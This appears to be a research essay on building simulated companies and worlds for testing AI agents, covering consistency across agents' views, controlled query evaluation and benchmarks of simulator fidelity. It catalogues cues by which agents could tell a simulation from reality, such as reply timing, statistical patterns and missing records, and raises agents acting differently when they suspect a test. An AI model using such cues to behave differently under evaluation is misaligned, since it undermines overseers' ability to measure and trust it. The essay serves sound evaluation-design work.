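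No two of the agents can open the same record, so a simulator that checks only shared records has nothing to compare. It might report 42 chairs and $60,100, which is ten chairs too few and $800 too much. The figures look reasonable even together, since 30 more chairs and $1,200 less in the bank suggest that a chair costs $40. The error becomes apparent once the purchasing agent mentions its order.

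The simulator could still generate an explanation. Perhaps ten chairs arrived broken, and the supplier took a fifth off the price of the other thirty as an apology. But then there should be a damage report, a returns slip and a corrected invoice, and the agents can ask to see all of them.

### What the agents know together

A definition of knowledge from computer science makes the problem precise. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) studied networks of computers that each see only part of what is happening. By their definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible world where the agent would have the same view.

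Suppose a chair could cost $40, $50 or $80, and the supplier could send 25, 40 or 50 of them. That gives nine possible worlds. The company pays for the chairs that arrive and nothing else, and the table shows what it pays in each world.

| Price of a chair | 25 arrive | 40 arrive | 50 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| $50 | $1,250 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $80 | $2,000 | $3,200 | $4,000 |

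The purchasing agent knows the price is $50, which leaves three possible worlds, those in the middle row. The finance agent sees the balance fall by $2,000, which also leaves three possible worlds. Neither knows how many chairs arrived, but only one world fits both views, and in that world 40 chairs arrived.

Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if somebody who knew everything that each member knows would know it. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the sets of worlds that fit the three agents' views, the group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true throughout

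W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ W₃,

the worlds that belong to all three sets.

Now suppose the warehouse agent finds only 25 more chairs. Any two of the agents can still both be right. The purchasing and warehouse agents would conclude that the supplier sent part of the order, while the warehouse and finance agents would conclude that a chair costs $80. But no world fits all three views, so the views are pairwise consistent but not globally consistent.

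The set of remaining worlds can't become empty in the networks that Halpern and Moses describe. They count only true things as knowledge, so the actual world always fits every view. An on-demand simulator has no actual world, so the set can become empty without any visible error.

The definition also assumes that agents reach every conclusion their views support, however long that would take. It therefore describes the most that any agents could learn, and real agents will learn less.

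A weaker standard lets the simulator do less work. Halpern and Moses call an assumption "internally knowledge consistent" if no computer will ever receive information that contradicts it, even if the assumption is false. For a test, this would mean that each agent's history could have come from a real company. The definition applies to each history separately, so two agents who can never communicate may have histories that fit different companies. If one can write to the other, however, any message becomes part of the recipient's history, which must still fit a real company.

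### Why the simulator can't list every consequence

If agents can exchange whatever they know, the joint scope has to include every fact f such that

V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ V₃ ∪ B ⊨ f.

Here V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the contents of the three views, ⊨ means "logically implies", and B is the agents' background knowledge, including arithmetic and the rule that chairs don't vanish.

Nobody can compute this set exactly for a whole company, or even write B out in full. With 300 yes-or-no facts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible worlds, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods often avoid checking them all, but as with checking global consistency, none is known to be fast in every case. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always decide what follows if the rules can also refer to every order or every employee without limit.

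A simulator that tracks only what each agent has learned so far has more to check after every message. Suppose the finance agent has 50 facts and the warehouse agent sends it 50 more. The finance agent can now compare 4,950 pairs of facts, up from 1,225, and 161,700 groups of three, up from 19,600. It may also use a new conclusion to decide what to ask next, and the answers add more facts.

Even a message that repeats what everybody knows can have this effect. Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle in which two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each child then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes. So both say yes the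 second time.

Both children could already see that somebody was muddy. But if the father hadn't said so aloud, they would have kept answering no forever, because neither could have learned anything from the other's first answer. Likewise, a simulator has to account for a company-wide notice even if every agent already knew its contents.

Halpern and Moses point out that when agents all work from one shared memory, each member knows everything the group knows. Three AI agents that keep all their notes in one folder come close to this, so the simulator should treat them almost as a single agent with a very large view.

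### Where indirect evidence comes from

The chairs and the bank balance are an example of conserved totals. Goods and money don't disappear, so whatever leaves one account has to appear in another. This is among the easier kinds of evidence to get right, because ordinary code can record the delivery once, add 40 to the stock and subtract $2,000 from the balance.

Events also leave physical and causal traces. If 40 chairs came in through the loading dock, then the dock door opened, somebody signed for the delivery, and the packaging went out with the rubbish. An agent that learns from the security log that the door stayed shut all day has evidence against the delivery without counting any chairs.

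Timing can expose a contradiction between records that are each plausible. One record may show a truck leaving a depot at nine and another may show it reaching a warehouse at ten, but they can't both be true if the two places are 300 kilometres apart. Agents can also time the simulator's replies. If it takes four seconds to generate a record and a tenth of a second to look one up, they can tell which records already existed.

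Agents can also notice when something they expected is missing. Suppose the warehouse agent receives 30 deliveries in a month, but the finance agent never sees a delivery charge, either from a carrier or on a supplier's invoice. No two values conflict, but somebody should have billed for the deliveries. An on-demand simulator can easily miss this, because no agent asks for a bill that should arrive unprompted.

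Other errors show up only in statistics over many cases. In large collections of amounts that range from a few dollars to many thousands, about 30% usually begin with the digit 1. Auditors use this regularity, known as Benford's law, to look for invented figures. A simulator that used every first digit equally often would start only 11% of its invoice totals with a 1.

The last kind of evidence is the knowledge of the real world that agents built on language models bring from outside the simulation. If a supplier's letterhead gives a street in Chicago with a Boston postcode, an agent can spot the mistake without checking a second record or asking a colleague.

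Researchers who publish statistics about people have a similar problem. If a report gives a company's average salary as $60,000, a reader who knows that Ana earns $5,000 more than the average can work out that she earns $65,000. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) describes Dwork's proof that any release that is at all informative discloses something about somebody to a reader with the right outside knowledge. A simulator can't account for all of its agents' outside knowledge either, but it can copy public facts such as postcodes from real sources.

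### How a database keeps a secret from someone who can reason

Computer scientists have studied indirect evidence most thoroughly in database security. A user who isn't allowed to read a secret may be able to work it out from several answers that are each harmless on their own, which is called the inference problem. Controlled query evaluation, which Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet proposed in 1983, checks whether each answer would let the user do this before showing it.

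Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, describe a version that handles yes-or-no questions by lying:

1. The system starts a log with whatever it assumes the user already knows.
2. When the user asks a question, the system looks up the true answer.
3. It tests whether the log and the true answer together would imply a secret.
4. If they wouldn't, it gives the true answer. If they would, it gives the opposite answer.
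5. It adds the answer it gave to the log, whether or not that answer was true.

Suppose a system must keep Ana's upcoming dismissal secret, and the user knows that anyone whose building pass ends on Friday will be dismissed. The user asks whether Ana's pass ends on Friday. It does, but answering yes would reveal the secret, so the system says no and records the lie. From then on, it checks each new answer against a log in which Ana's pass doesn't end on Friday.

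In *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Weibert count a secret as protected if some other database, in which the secret isn't true, would give the same answers to the same questions. A user who has seen only those answers can't tell which database produced them. This is again a test about possible worlds, and Biskup and Tadros express it in a framework for systems of several agents in *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*.

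A simulator can use nearly the same procedure, with the record of commitments as the log. In step 2 it invents a candidate answer, because it has no true one to look up. In step 3 it tests whether the record, the candidate and the background knowledge could all be true of at least one possible company. If they couldn't, it tries another candidate.

Biskup and Tadros treat each user separately, which isn't enough when users talk to each other. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) instead treats all users' questions as one sequence from a single user. This keeps the secrets safe even if users pool their answers, although one user may get a less helpful answer because of another user's question. In the company, the simulator would likewise check the finance agent's bank balance against the warehouse agent's count, even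 if those two agents have never exchanged a message.

### When no answer is safe

Lying can lead into a trap. Let s₁ be the secret that Ana will be dismissed and s₂ the secret that Ben will be. The user has heard from a reliable colleague that at least one of them will be dismissed, so the log begins with "s₁ or s₂".

The user asks about Ana. A yes would reveal s₁, so the system says no. The user then asks about Ben, and a yes would reveal s₂, so the system says no again. The log now contains "s₁ or s₂", "not s₁" and "not s₂", which can't all be true, so the user knows that the system has lied.

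The system went wrong before its second answer. When it said no about Ana, the user could conclude that Ben would be dismissed. A yes would have revealed the other secret, so neither answer to the first question was safe.

To fix this, the system protects the disjunction D of all the secrets from the start. D is the statement "s₁ or s₂ or s₃ …", which is true if at least one secret is true. The system changes any answer that would let the user infer D, even if the answer wouldn't reveal which secret is true.

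With this rule, at least one answer is always safe. If both a yes and a no to some question would let the user infer D, the user could already infer D without asking, because one of the two answers must be correct. The system rules this out by never letting the log imply D. For the same reason, the method can't be used if the user already knows at the start that Ana or Ben will go.

The repair also makes the system withhold useful answers. It must now deny that anyone will be dismissed, even though admitting this would not identify anyone. If the list of possible secrets covers all 10,000 employees, the denial isn't believable. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* gives a similar example, in which a rule meant to protect patients hides whether a hospital has any patients.

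In *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024) avoid this by writing rules about what users may learn. One rule lets users know that the hospital has patients but not who they are. Another lets them learn that a person is a patient only if they can also learn that the person agreed to the disclosure.

A simulator can get stuck in the same way when its earlier answers leave no possible value for the next one. After the purchasing agent has seen a price of $50 and the warehouse agent has counted 25 new chairs, the only payment in the table that fits is $1,250. If the bank has already told the finance agent that the payment will be $2,000, no balance is right. A similar fix is to make sure that at least one complete company always fits everything in the record. The simulator can then answer any question as that company would.

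### Lying, refusing and telling a cover story

A system that refuses to answer puts nothing false in the log, but its refusals can reveal information. If it answered "no" about people whose jobs were safe and refused to answer about everyone else, a refusal would mean yes. So it has to refuse in both cases, which withholds many harmless answers. A system that lies avoids those refusals but has to protect the disjunction.

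Biskup and Weibert combine the two methods for databases that may have no information on a question, so the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not recorded". If the true answer would reveal a secret, the system gives a safe one instead, and it refuses only if all three would reveal a secret. This protects the secrets from a user who knows that the database records at least one of the two dismissals. If the user asks about Ana, "yes" would reveal her dismissal, and either "no" or "not recorded" would reveal Ben's. The system refuses whatever the truth is, so the user learns nothing from the refusal.

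In a simulated company, the simulator can refuse a request with an "access denied" message. This is realistic, since most employees can't open most files, and it doesn't commit the simulator to an answer. But if access fails only when an answer would cause trouble, agents may notice the pattern, so the tester should set each agent's permissions before the test begins.

Censoring only some answers can be worse than lying or refusing to answer. In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, the system says that somebody belongs to a group, then returns an empty list when the user asks who. If the user knows that only one name is secret, the empty list reveals it. If the group had a second member whose name wasn't secret, the system could list that person and the user wouldn't notice the omission.

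Bonatti and colleagues also discuss a database that must not reveal that anyone is both a minor and a convicted criminal. Bob is both, so the system could reveal either fact about him, but not both. A cautious system might answer yes only if the answer is yes under both options. It then answers yes when a user asks whether Bob is a minor or has a record, but no when the user asks about each separately. A user who knows how the system works can conclude that both are true.

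Their own method, the "longest honeymoon", gives true answers for as long as possible. It confirms that Bob is one or the other, then that Bob is a minor, and only then denies that Bob has a record. A database in which Bob is a minor with no record would give the same answers. If the user had asked about the record before Bob's age, the system would have confirmed the record and denied that Bob was a minor. Since the answers depend on the order of the questions, separate copies of the system would need to share a log.

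Checking can be slow even when the rules are simple. In *Indistinguishability in controlled query evaluation over prioritized description logic ontologies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2025) used DL-Lite, a language limited to rules such as "whoever manages an agency works for it". Finding the answers that are true under every acceptable way of censoring the data is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the system keeps only the individual facts found in every acceptable censored version, an ordinary database query is enough, but the system reveals less. For example, it would no longer confirm that Bob is a minor or has a record.

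Marconi, Rieti and Rosati (2026), in *Tractable Query Answering under Epistemic Confidentiality Policies in Description Logic Ontologies*, have since built software for rules about what users may know and tested it on an existing benchmark. But DL-Lite can't express the rule that the payment equals the price times the number of chairs, so even the opening example needs a more expressive logic.

Agents also learn from trying to change things. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert show that both accepting and rejecting a change can reveal a fact. Suppose at least one of two guards, Ana and Ben, must always be on duty. If an agent puts Ana on duty and the system confirms that her status changed, the agent learns that she was off duty, so Ben was on duty. Or suppose only one delivery can use the dock at ten o'clock. If the system rejects a delivery of chairs for that time, the agent learns that another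 delivery is coming then.

The method checks what a user could infer from each response. If truthfully rejecting a change would reveal a secret, the system may report that the change succeeded but leave the database as it was. A simulator needs the same check for every order, booking and cancellation.

A cover story is a false account that the designers prepare in advance. Multilevel databases, which give users access according to their security clearance, can store different versions of a record for different levels. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert explain that if a user with low clearance tries to add a record that already exists at a secret level, a rejection would reveal that it exists. So the database accepts the new record and keeps both, which is called polyinstantiation. Designers can use the same arrangement to show directors that Ana will be dismissed and everybody else that she is going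 on a training course.

Everybody at one level gets the same cover story, and its designers can work out the details beforehand. But the story needs supporting evidence: if it says that Ana is going on a course, the finance agent may look for the fee and the hotel bill. The arrangement also assumes that people with high clearance won't tell the others what they know. Agents that may send each other anything have no such restriction, so giving the warehouse agent and the finance agent different versions of a delivery would create the contradiction the simulator is meant to prevent.

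### A database has something to hide

A database that returns only true answers would never contradict itself, so it needs to check only for leaks. A world generated on demand may have no true state to report, so its answers must be kept consistent some other way.

In return, the simulator has more freedom because it has no true value to hide, and any company that fits the record will do. A database that falsely reports a successful change has to maintain two versions from then on, whereas a simulator's report that an order went through makes it true.

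Database administrators can also list their secrets. But the main secret of a simulated company is that the company doesn't exist, and no record contains that fact for a rule to protect. Bonatti and colleagues assume that the user knows the list of possible secrets and the method that protects them. Testers have good reason to assume something similar about an AI model, because it may have read published descriptions of how testers build simulations.

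The requirement in the security proofs is also too weak, because it is met if any other database could have given the same answers, however unlikely that database is. A simulator also has to consider how probable its explanations are together, as alibi generation does for pedestrians. The agents would notice a pattern if it explained every mismatch with broken chairs and a discount.

For facts that depend closely on one another, such as stock, orders and payments, the simplest solution may be to keep a small authoritative state, meaning one complete set of figures that fits everything the agents have seen. The simulator then doesn't have to work out everything the agents could infer about the chairs. It can leave other details, such as the supplier's apology and the colour of its carpet, undecided until someone asks about them.

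## How well do AI-generated worlds hold together?

When the purchasing agent cancels an order for chairs, the simulator has to write a reply and also update the order's status, the dock schedule, the cash forecast and the purchasing log. If it doesn't update the dock schedule, the purchasing agent won't notice, because the reply it got was correct. The warehouse agent may later find the dock still reserved for the cancelled delivery.

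*EnvSimBench* measures how often language models get such updates right. Its 400 samples come from 167 small simulated services, such as a mutual-fund manager and a login system. In each sample, the model receives the complete current state, an action, and the code that carries out the action. It must predict the reply and list every change to the state. The developers obtained the correct answers by running the code.

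In a test of seven models, the models left the state alone at least 99% of the time when an action changed nothing. When an action changed something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. The test's developers call this drop the "state-change cliff". They later repeated the test with 1,300 samples, 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the scores of the worst and best models.

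| Changes caused by the action | Whole state right, 400 samples | Whole state right, 1,300 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |

The scores recover at seven changes because many of those actions repeat the same change. For example, blocking ten consecutive days on a rental calendar causes ten changes, and six models got all ten right. The models fail when they have to work out several different values from one action.

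The scoring is strict, and some of the failures wouldn't matter in an invented company. One sample checks a login code and changes five values, including the time of the check. The model Qwen3.5 found all five places to change but failed because its time was 34 seconds off. It could not have predicted what the computer's clock would show. Values like this appear in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. A simulator that makes up the company can choose a time and record it.

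The other failures are more worrying. In 68% to 79% of the failures where an action should have created a new entry, such as a line in a log, the models left it out. In one sample, somebody returns a piece of equipment. Four models gave the equipment a plausible status that the code never uses, and five omitted the log entry. Four models also rejected three valid wildlife sightings. One called the sightings duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

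For four of the seven models, between half and two-thirds of the failures with three or more changes still came with exactly the right reply. An agent reading only the reply could not have detected the error. In the company, the error would show up when a second agent looked at the same facts in a different way.

Letting the models reason before answering barely helped, and their scores on state-changing actions stayed between 19% and 25%. The developers also trained a much smaller model specifically for the task. It scored 45.3% overall, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven other models, but it too got almost nothing right when there were five changes.

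These results are a strong reason to have ordinary code track the state of the world. The models in the test had to imagine running a program that a computer could have run instantly. The test can't measure how well a model would do where no such program exists, because there would be no right answer to compare with. The models are also a generation behind those in the newest simulators, so the scores may not apply to newer models.

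### One reply at a time, and many in a row

Another way to check a simulator is to compare its replies with recordings of a real system. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) does this with 2,170 moments recorded while AI agents used real terminals, websites, phones and other software. The simulator is given everything in the session up to each moment and predicts what the real system did next. A language model then compares the prediction with the real response. File contents have to match exactly, but a timestamp only has to be plausible, which avoids the problem with the login code.

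The best simulator, which the team trained for the purpose, scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Web search was the hardest area, with no model scoring above 38, while the best score in software engineering was about 68. The simulators generally did best on format and consistency with earlier content, and worst on factual accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for simulating an invented company, because details such as its bank balance don't have to match real ones.

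But this test always gives the simulator the true history, so a mistake at one moment doesn't carry over to the next. In a live session, the simulator would have to continue from its own mistakes.

Long and colleagues tested whole sessions. An agent first solved tasks in a real text game, then in a simulated version of it. They then replayed the agent's moves from the simulation in the real game. In ALFWorld, a game of household chores, they did this for 100 tasks.

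| How the agent played | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| In the real game | 93% |
| In a world run by a plainly prompted language model | 97% |
| The same moves replayed in the real game | 3% |
| In the world run by Long and colleagues' simulator | 88% |
| The same moves replayed in the real game | 85% |

The prompted model let so many moves succeed that the agent did better in the simulated world than in the real one, but those moves almost never worked in the real game. In a second game, about science experiments, the agent's success rate fell from 92.5% in the prompted world to 45% when its moves were replayed in the real game. With the full simulator, it fell from 87.5% to 60%. The full simulator is therefore better in both games, but in the second its 60% is still below the 85% of tasks the agent solved when it played the real game directly.

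Their simulator has the reference book, the table of current facts and the checking program described earlier. It also guards against importing a fact from the wrong session, a mistake that keeping a record of commitments makes more likely. For example, an old recording in the reference book of someone opening a file called report.txt shows how the system displays a file, but not that the file exists today. The simulator therefore labels each recording it looks up as support for its answer, as uncertain, or as a guide to format only.

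It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from keeping a record. When Long and colleagues scored single replies, the record-keeping program alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average only from 69.5 to 70.8. Putting the reference book in the prompt raised it to 74.4, and using both raised it to 75.9. Single replies are a poor test of a record, though, because a record is mainly useful many turns later. The replay experiment is a better test, but it compared only the full system with the plain prompt.

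The agent in these games sees only the simulator's replies, not the table of facts. This separation is enough when a simulator has a single agent.

### The same agents in different simulators

Hu and colleagues had no real system to compare with, because places like nuclear plants and emergency departments won't let a benchmark use their systems, so they ran the same eight agents on the same tasks with three different language models as the simulator. The agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator and 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, but only 29.3% with GPT-5.2.

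GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents under all three simulators, but as a simulator it was responsible for both the invented hospital rooms and the missing specialist. Being good at a job evidently doesn't make a model good at simulating the workplace. In a third case, a customer wanted to return a damaged item containing a hazardous battery. The order was from November 2023 and had a 30-day return window. GPT-5.2 assumed it was 2026 and refused the return. Its instructions didn't require it to check the date, and doing so made the task impossible to solve.

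A real shop might have refused too. The simulator broke its specification by being too realistic, and an agent looking for contradictions would have found none. A tester who wants to measure agents needs the simulator's output to be consistent with the test's assumptions as well as with earlier output.

Part of the gap between simulators comes from how Hu and colleagues built the benchmark. They generated the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator and discarded any that no agent could solve in that setup. Another simulator might interpret one of the remaining tasks differently and make it impossible. This probably explains some of GPT-5.2's poor result, but Qwen 3.5 Plus had the same disadvantage and lost only 4.5 points.

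Rankings were more consistent than scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus produced the same order for 24 of the 28 pairs of agents, and the other four pairs all involved mid-ranked agents. A tester who only wants to know which of two agents is more capable can therefore tolerate some simulator error, but a ranking is little help in determining whether an agent ever does something dangerous.

Hu and colleagues also planted errors in the simulator's responses, which gives an idea of how much missing facts reduce agents' success. In one condition the simulator occasionally returned shortened lists, empty fields or outdated values without warning. In another it returned obvious error messages. The nine agents completed 67.5% of tasks with no planted errors, 62.6% with the obvious ones and 53.4% with the silent ones. By default each task had two errors, each lasting two steps, and asking again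 later would have returned the right data.

### Building lamps in a simulated Cairo

*Memphis* is the most detailed account of what goes wrong when a language model has to simulate a whole city. In October 2026, its developers had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two real workers in Cairo by chat. The model had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built as possible, and the workers built two lamps. Its simulation recreates the first two shifts so that other models can attempt the job.

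The early versions ran on written rules. An engine stored the state of the city and a fixed list of actions a worker could take, while language models turned the manager's messages into those actions and wrote the workers' replies. Every round of audits exposed another gap in the rules, and each fix added a special case that sometimes broke something else. In a later version with a smaller engine, the agent delivered no lamps in the first four trials it finished. The developers then had a single language model run the city, with 65 lines of instructions. After that, they could usually fix an error by adding a fact or rewording a sentence.

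In an early trial of this version, the 14 finished lamps never arrived because the simulated workers couldn't look up the address offline. In another trial, the workers found the same address without trouble. Each world was consistent, and no agent inside either could have detected anything wrong. But the difference made comparisons between agents unfair, since one would have scored 14 and another zero for the same work. The remedy was to add the fact that the address is on an ordinary street next to a named mall.

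The facts file now settles such things before a trial begins. It holds about 195 kilobytes of text, with entries for the 23 businesses that the real workers or their AI manager dealt with, including stock, prices and what the staff said. For things nobody had seen, such as the stock of other shops or how many lamps a technician can wire in a day, a program draws a value from a plausible range. It makes these draws once for each of five seeds, so every trial with the same seed takes place in the same city. A result that holds for all five seeds doesn't depend on one guess about a shop.

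With the file in place, the model isn't allowed to invent a shop, an item, a price, a service or a skill, but it still improvises conversations, routes and the course of each errand. So *Memphis* generates events on demand and takes most of what exists from a fixed state. This makes the city more reliable but smaller. A simulated worker can't find a shop that isn't in the file, and in one trial the agent spent its first search for lights in a district the file doesn't cover.

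### What the notes left out

The model that runs the city starts a new session each time the server calls it, which happened between 137 and 255 times in each of the final trials with GPT-6.1 Sol as the manager. Its own notes are its only memory of the trial and serve as its record of commitments. The developers noticed only after the final trials that these notes recorded events but left out the rules that applied to particular shops and people, so the model sometimes mistook its earlier improvisations for established facts.

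This was probably why a technician in one trial refused three times to commit to wiring another batch of lamps, even though the facts file gave the technician enough capacity. The agent then dropped a planned search for lamp stands. The model that audited the trial estimated a chance of about 45% that the refusal lowered the final count.

An on-demand simulator is supposed to treat its inventions as facts once an agent has seen them. This causes problems when the simulator also has facts that came before those inventions. A record of commitments should therefore note the source of each entry, so that the simulator can distinguish a rule of the world from a remark it improvised. A newer version of *Memphis* has the model quote each fact it applies, but the published results don't use that version.

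By default, the model also made problems too rare or too minor. In one early trial, the agent had workers tape strips of lights inside cardboard tubes, an untested design, and every lamp worked. When the instructions left it to the model to decide when workers made mistakes, all nine mistakes were small, such as a late report. The developers counted how often things had gone wrong in the real Cairo and instructed the model to generate setbacks at those rates. They also added a separate program that randomly selects when a worker makes a mistake and what kind, so the model only acts it out.

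Of the eight kinds of setback compared, six then occurred at rates compatible with the real ones, but the other two had become too common. All 44 long car rides in the ten final trials took longer than the app had estimated, compared with four out of six in reality. A worker's first request for an item failed 83% of the time, instead of 63%.

The file contained an error of the same kind as the always-punctual trucks. Real technicians missed three of five promised times, and the developers meant the simulated ones to be late as often. But they wrote lateness into only one technician's entry, so the technicians who did the wiring were on time for all 20 jobs. Even if real technicians were late only 27% of the time, the low end of the developers' estimate, 20 punctual jobs in a row would happen about once in 500 tries. The auditors missed the error because they checked each event against the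 file, and every event matched it.

For those audits, a separate copy of Claude Opus 5.5 read everything the simulator had received and written. The final version of the simulator ran 40 trials, ten with GPT-6.1 Sol as the manager and 30 with Opus 5.5. In 31 trials, the auditors judged that nothing outside the agent's control had changed the number of lamps. In the other nine, they found errors that might have mattered, including one that probably did. One human reviewer checked four audits, agreed with three of the verdicts and accepted 13 of the 19 reported errors.

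That is a good record for a world that a language model runs for two simulated shifts. But the audits measure only whether the city stayed consistent with its file, and the developers acknowledge that there is no evidence yet that an agent with a high score in *Memphis* would also manage real people well. They derive a limit on how far simulator errors can shift an agent's score, but they don't estimate those errors, which they would need to do to calculate the limit.

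### Code can fail quietly too

A simulated world still needs checks even when code does its bookkeeping. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) built a simulated Hong Kong investment firm with 415 invented contacts and had one AI agent email clients their quarterly results. Only some contacts had agreed to receive these emails, and the experiment was meant to test whether a manager's complaints about low numbers would push the agent to email the others.

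During the pilot, the simulated tools gave wrong answers in four ways, none of which produced an error message:

- If the agent phrased a search in a way the tool didn't recognise, the tool reported that nobody matched.
- If the agent misspelled the name of a field, the tool ignored that condition. The agent then received the whole database while believing it had filtered it.
- Every client's portfolio showed the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't discover that it had looked up the wrong one.
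- The contacts were stored in the order a program had generated them, with the most eligible first. When the agent widened its search, it received 50 people it was mostly allowed to contact.

The last of these made the agent look well behaved. It couldn't write to the wrong people, whatever it intended, because the tool never showed them to it. Although no test failed, Voroshilov found the fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, then discarded 51 runs and wrote a script of 15 checks to run before each new one.

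Of the four, only the identical portfolios could easily have been exposed by a second agent, by comparing two clients. The other three are consistent from every agent's viewpoint. They show that an AI agent's sensible reaction to a broken tool looks just like a decision, so a tester reading the transcript may not be able to tell the two apart.

### More than one agent in a text world

All the text simulators above have one agent under test. *Memphis* has two workers and many shopkeepers, and under its instructions each knows only what they have learned or can see. But one language model plays them all from one set of notes and has to keep track of what each one knows. Nobody independent of the simulator compares two characters' views of the world.

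Concordia, a library that Google DeepMind released in 2023 for simulating groups of AI agents, is closer to the company with three agents. Each agent has its own memory, and a separate model simulates the rest of the world. This model is called the game master, after the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. An agent describes the action it is attempting in ordinary language. The game master determines whether the action is possible and what happens, then tells agents what they observe. It can also track quantities such as money or possessions as variables in code.

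This arrangement gives each agent a separate view and gives the simulator a place to keep commitments, but it doesn't ensure that the views agree. The game master is a language model writing one observation after another, so it can lose track of the dock slot as the models in *EnvSimBench* did. Concordia, a toolkit for building simulations, has no measure of how often this happens.

### Two players, two screens

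The most direct measurements of agreement between views come from video. Several AI models now generate a game's video frame by frame in response to a player's controls. Some do this for two players at once, each with their own screen. If one player breaks a block, it has to disappear from the other's screen too.

*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 495 cases in Minecraft, a game whose world is made of cubic blocks. Every block has a definite type and position, so a tester can say exactly what each screen should show. In some cases the players start in sight of each other, in some only one can see the other, and in the rest neither can. When neither can see the other, the two screens contain less information to help the model keep them consistent.

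The cases fall into seven groups:

| What happens | Cases | What the screens have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Players move and turn while the other stands still, copies them or does something else | 180 | Each view follows its own player's controls |
| One player moves in sight of the other | 20 | The same movement from both sides |
| One or both players place or break a block at a marked spot | 120 | The same change on both screens |
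| One player changes a block and the other comes back later | 50 | The change is still there |
| One player removes an obstacle in front of a building that the other can already see | 75 | The same building |
| Both players place different blocks on the same spot at once | 30 | One result, and one of the two blocks |
| One player sees a building, both look away, and the other player looks | 20 | The same building after 3.5 seconds out of sight |

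The sixth group is the video version of two agents trying to book the last truck at the same moment.

Xu and colleagues scored two multiplayer models, Solaris and Gamma-World, and a single-player version of Solaris on ten abilities, each from 0 to 100. For reference, they also scored recordings from the real game engine, which keeps one authoritative state.

| System | Average over ten abilities |
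|---|---|
| Real game engine | 91.69 |
| Gamma-World | 21.39 |
| Solaris, multiplayer | 20.88 |
| Solaris, single player | 10.06 |

The real engine is always consistent, so the eight points it lost presumably reflect scoring errors. The scoring relies on other AI models to estimate camera movements and judge pictures. People who compared the videos in pairs ranked the systems in the same order.

The difference between the two multiplayer models is too small to matter much. Gamma-World did better on several tests of control, shared changes and returning to a place, while Solaris was better at showing the same movement in both players' views and at resolving simultaneous actions. Both did far better than the single-player version when one player's action had to appear on the other's screen, so generating the views together helps.

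The three generative systems had very poor memory. None scored above 8.00 for keeping a change in place until the other player came back, or above 1.33 for showing a building with the right structure. None ever showed the second player the same building after both players had looked away. The scene often kept its general colours even when it lost its objects.

As Xu and colleagues point out, these scores combine two kinds of failure: failing to make the right change and failing to preserve it. The models often moved a player too far, failed to place the block, or placed the wrong kind. A case counts as a success for persistence only if the first player sees the right change and the second player sees it later. A model that placed the block correctly in 16% of cases and preserved it in half of those would score 8. A model that placed it correctly in 80% of cases and preserved it in a tenth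 of those would also score 8, although it preserved correctly placed blocks five times less often. Dividing the number of full successes by the number of cases in which the first step worked would separate the two kinds of failure.

### Drawing the views together or from one state

Solaris and Gamma-World produce both players' next frames in one step. If x stands for a frame and a for a player's controls, the model draws from

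P(next x for A, next x for B | earlier x and a for both players).

Because the model draws both players' frames together, it can make them agree at that moment. But its only information about the world comes from earlier frames and controls. A block that neither player is looking at appears only in older frames, and it is lost once the model stops using them.

The alternative is to keep a shared state outside the video model. *MultiGen* (2026) does this with an explicit memory of the world, which players' actions update and the system reads whenever it draws a view. The block then stays where it was until somebody moves it, no matter how long both players look away, and the model only has to draw what the memory contains. The system can still draw the contents wrongly or fail to update the memory after an action. *Memphis* divides the work in the same way, with the notes and the facts file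 recording the state of the city and the language model describing it.

Xu and colleagues didn't test a system of this kind, so their results can't show how much a shared state would help. The real engine's 70-point lead doesn't measure that benefit either, because the engine also never misplaces a block or moves a player too far.

Text simulators have much less trouble with those first steps. A language model asked to cancel an order will nearly always produce a message saying it has done so. The error comes later, when the model still lists the delivery as due at the dock. A text version of the persistence test would therefore measure memory more cleanly than the video version does, and it would take little compute. In this test, the purchasing agent would cancel an order, a few dozen unrelated messages would follow, and the warehouse agent would then ask what is due at the dock at ten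 o'clock.

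## Do AI agents notice the gaps, and do the gaps change a test's result?

If the simulator keeps a delivery on the dock schedule after the purchasing agent has cancelled it, the error can spoil the task itself. It can also spoil the test indirectly, but only if an agent takes the error as a sign that the company isn't real and behaves differently as a result. The warehouse agent might instead blame a careless colleague, or it might suspect a test and carry on as before.

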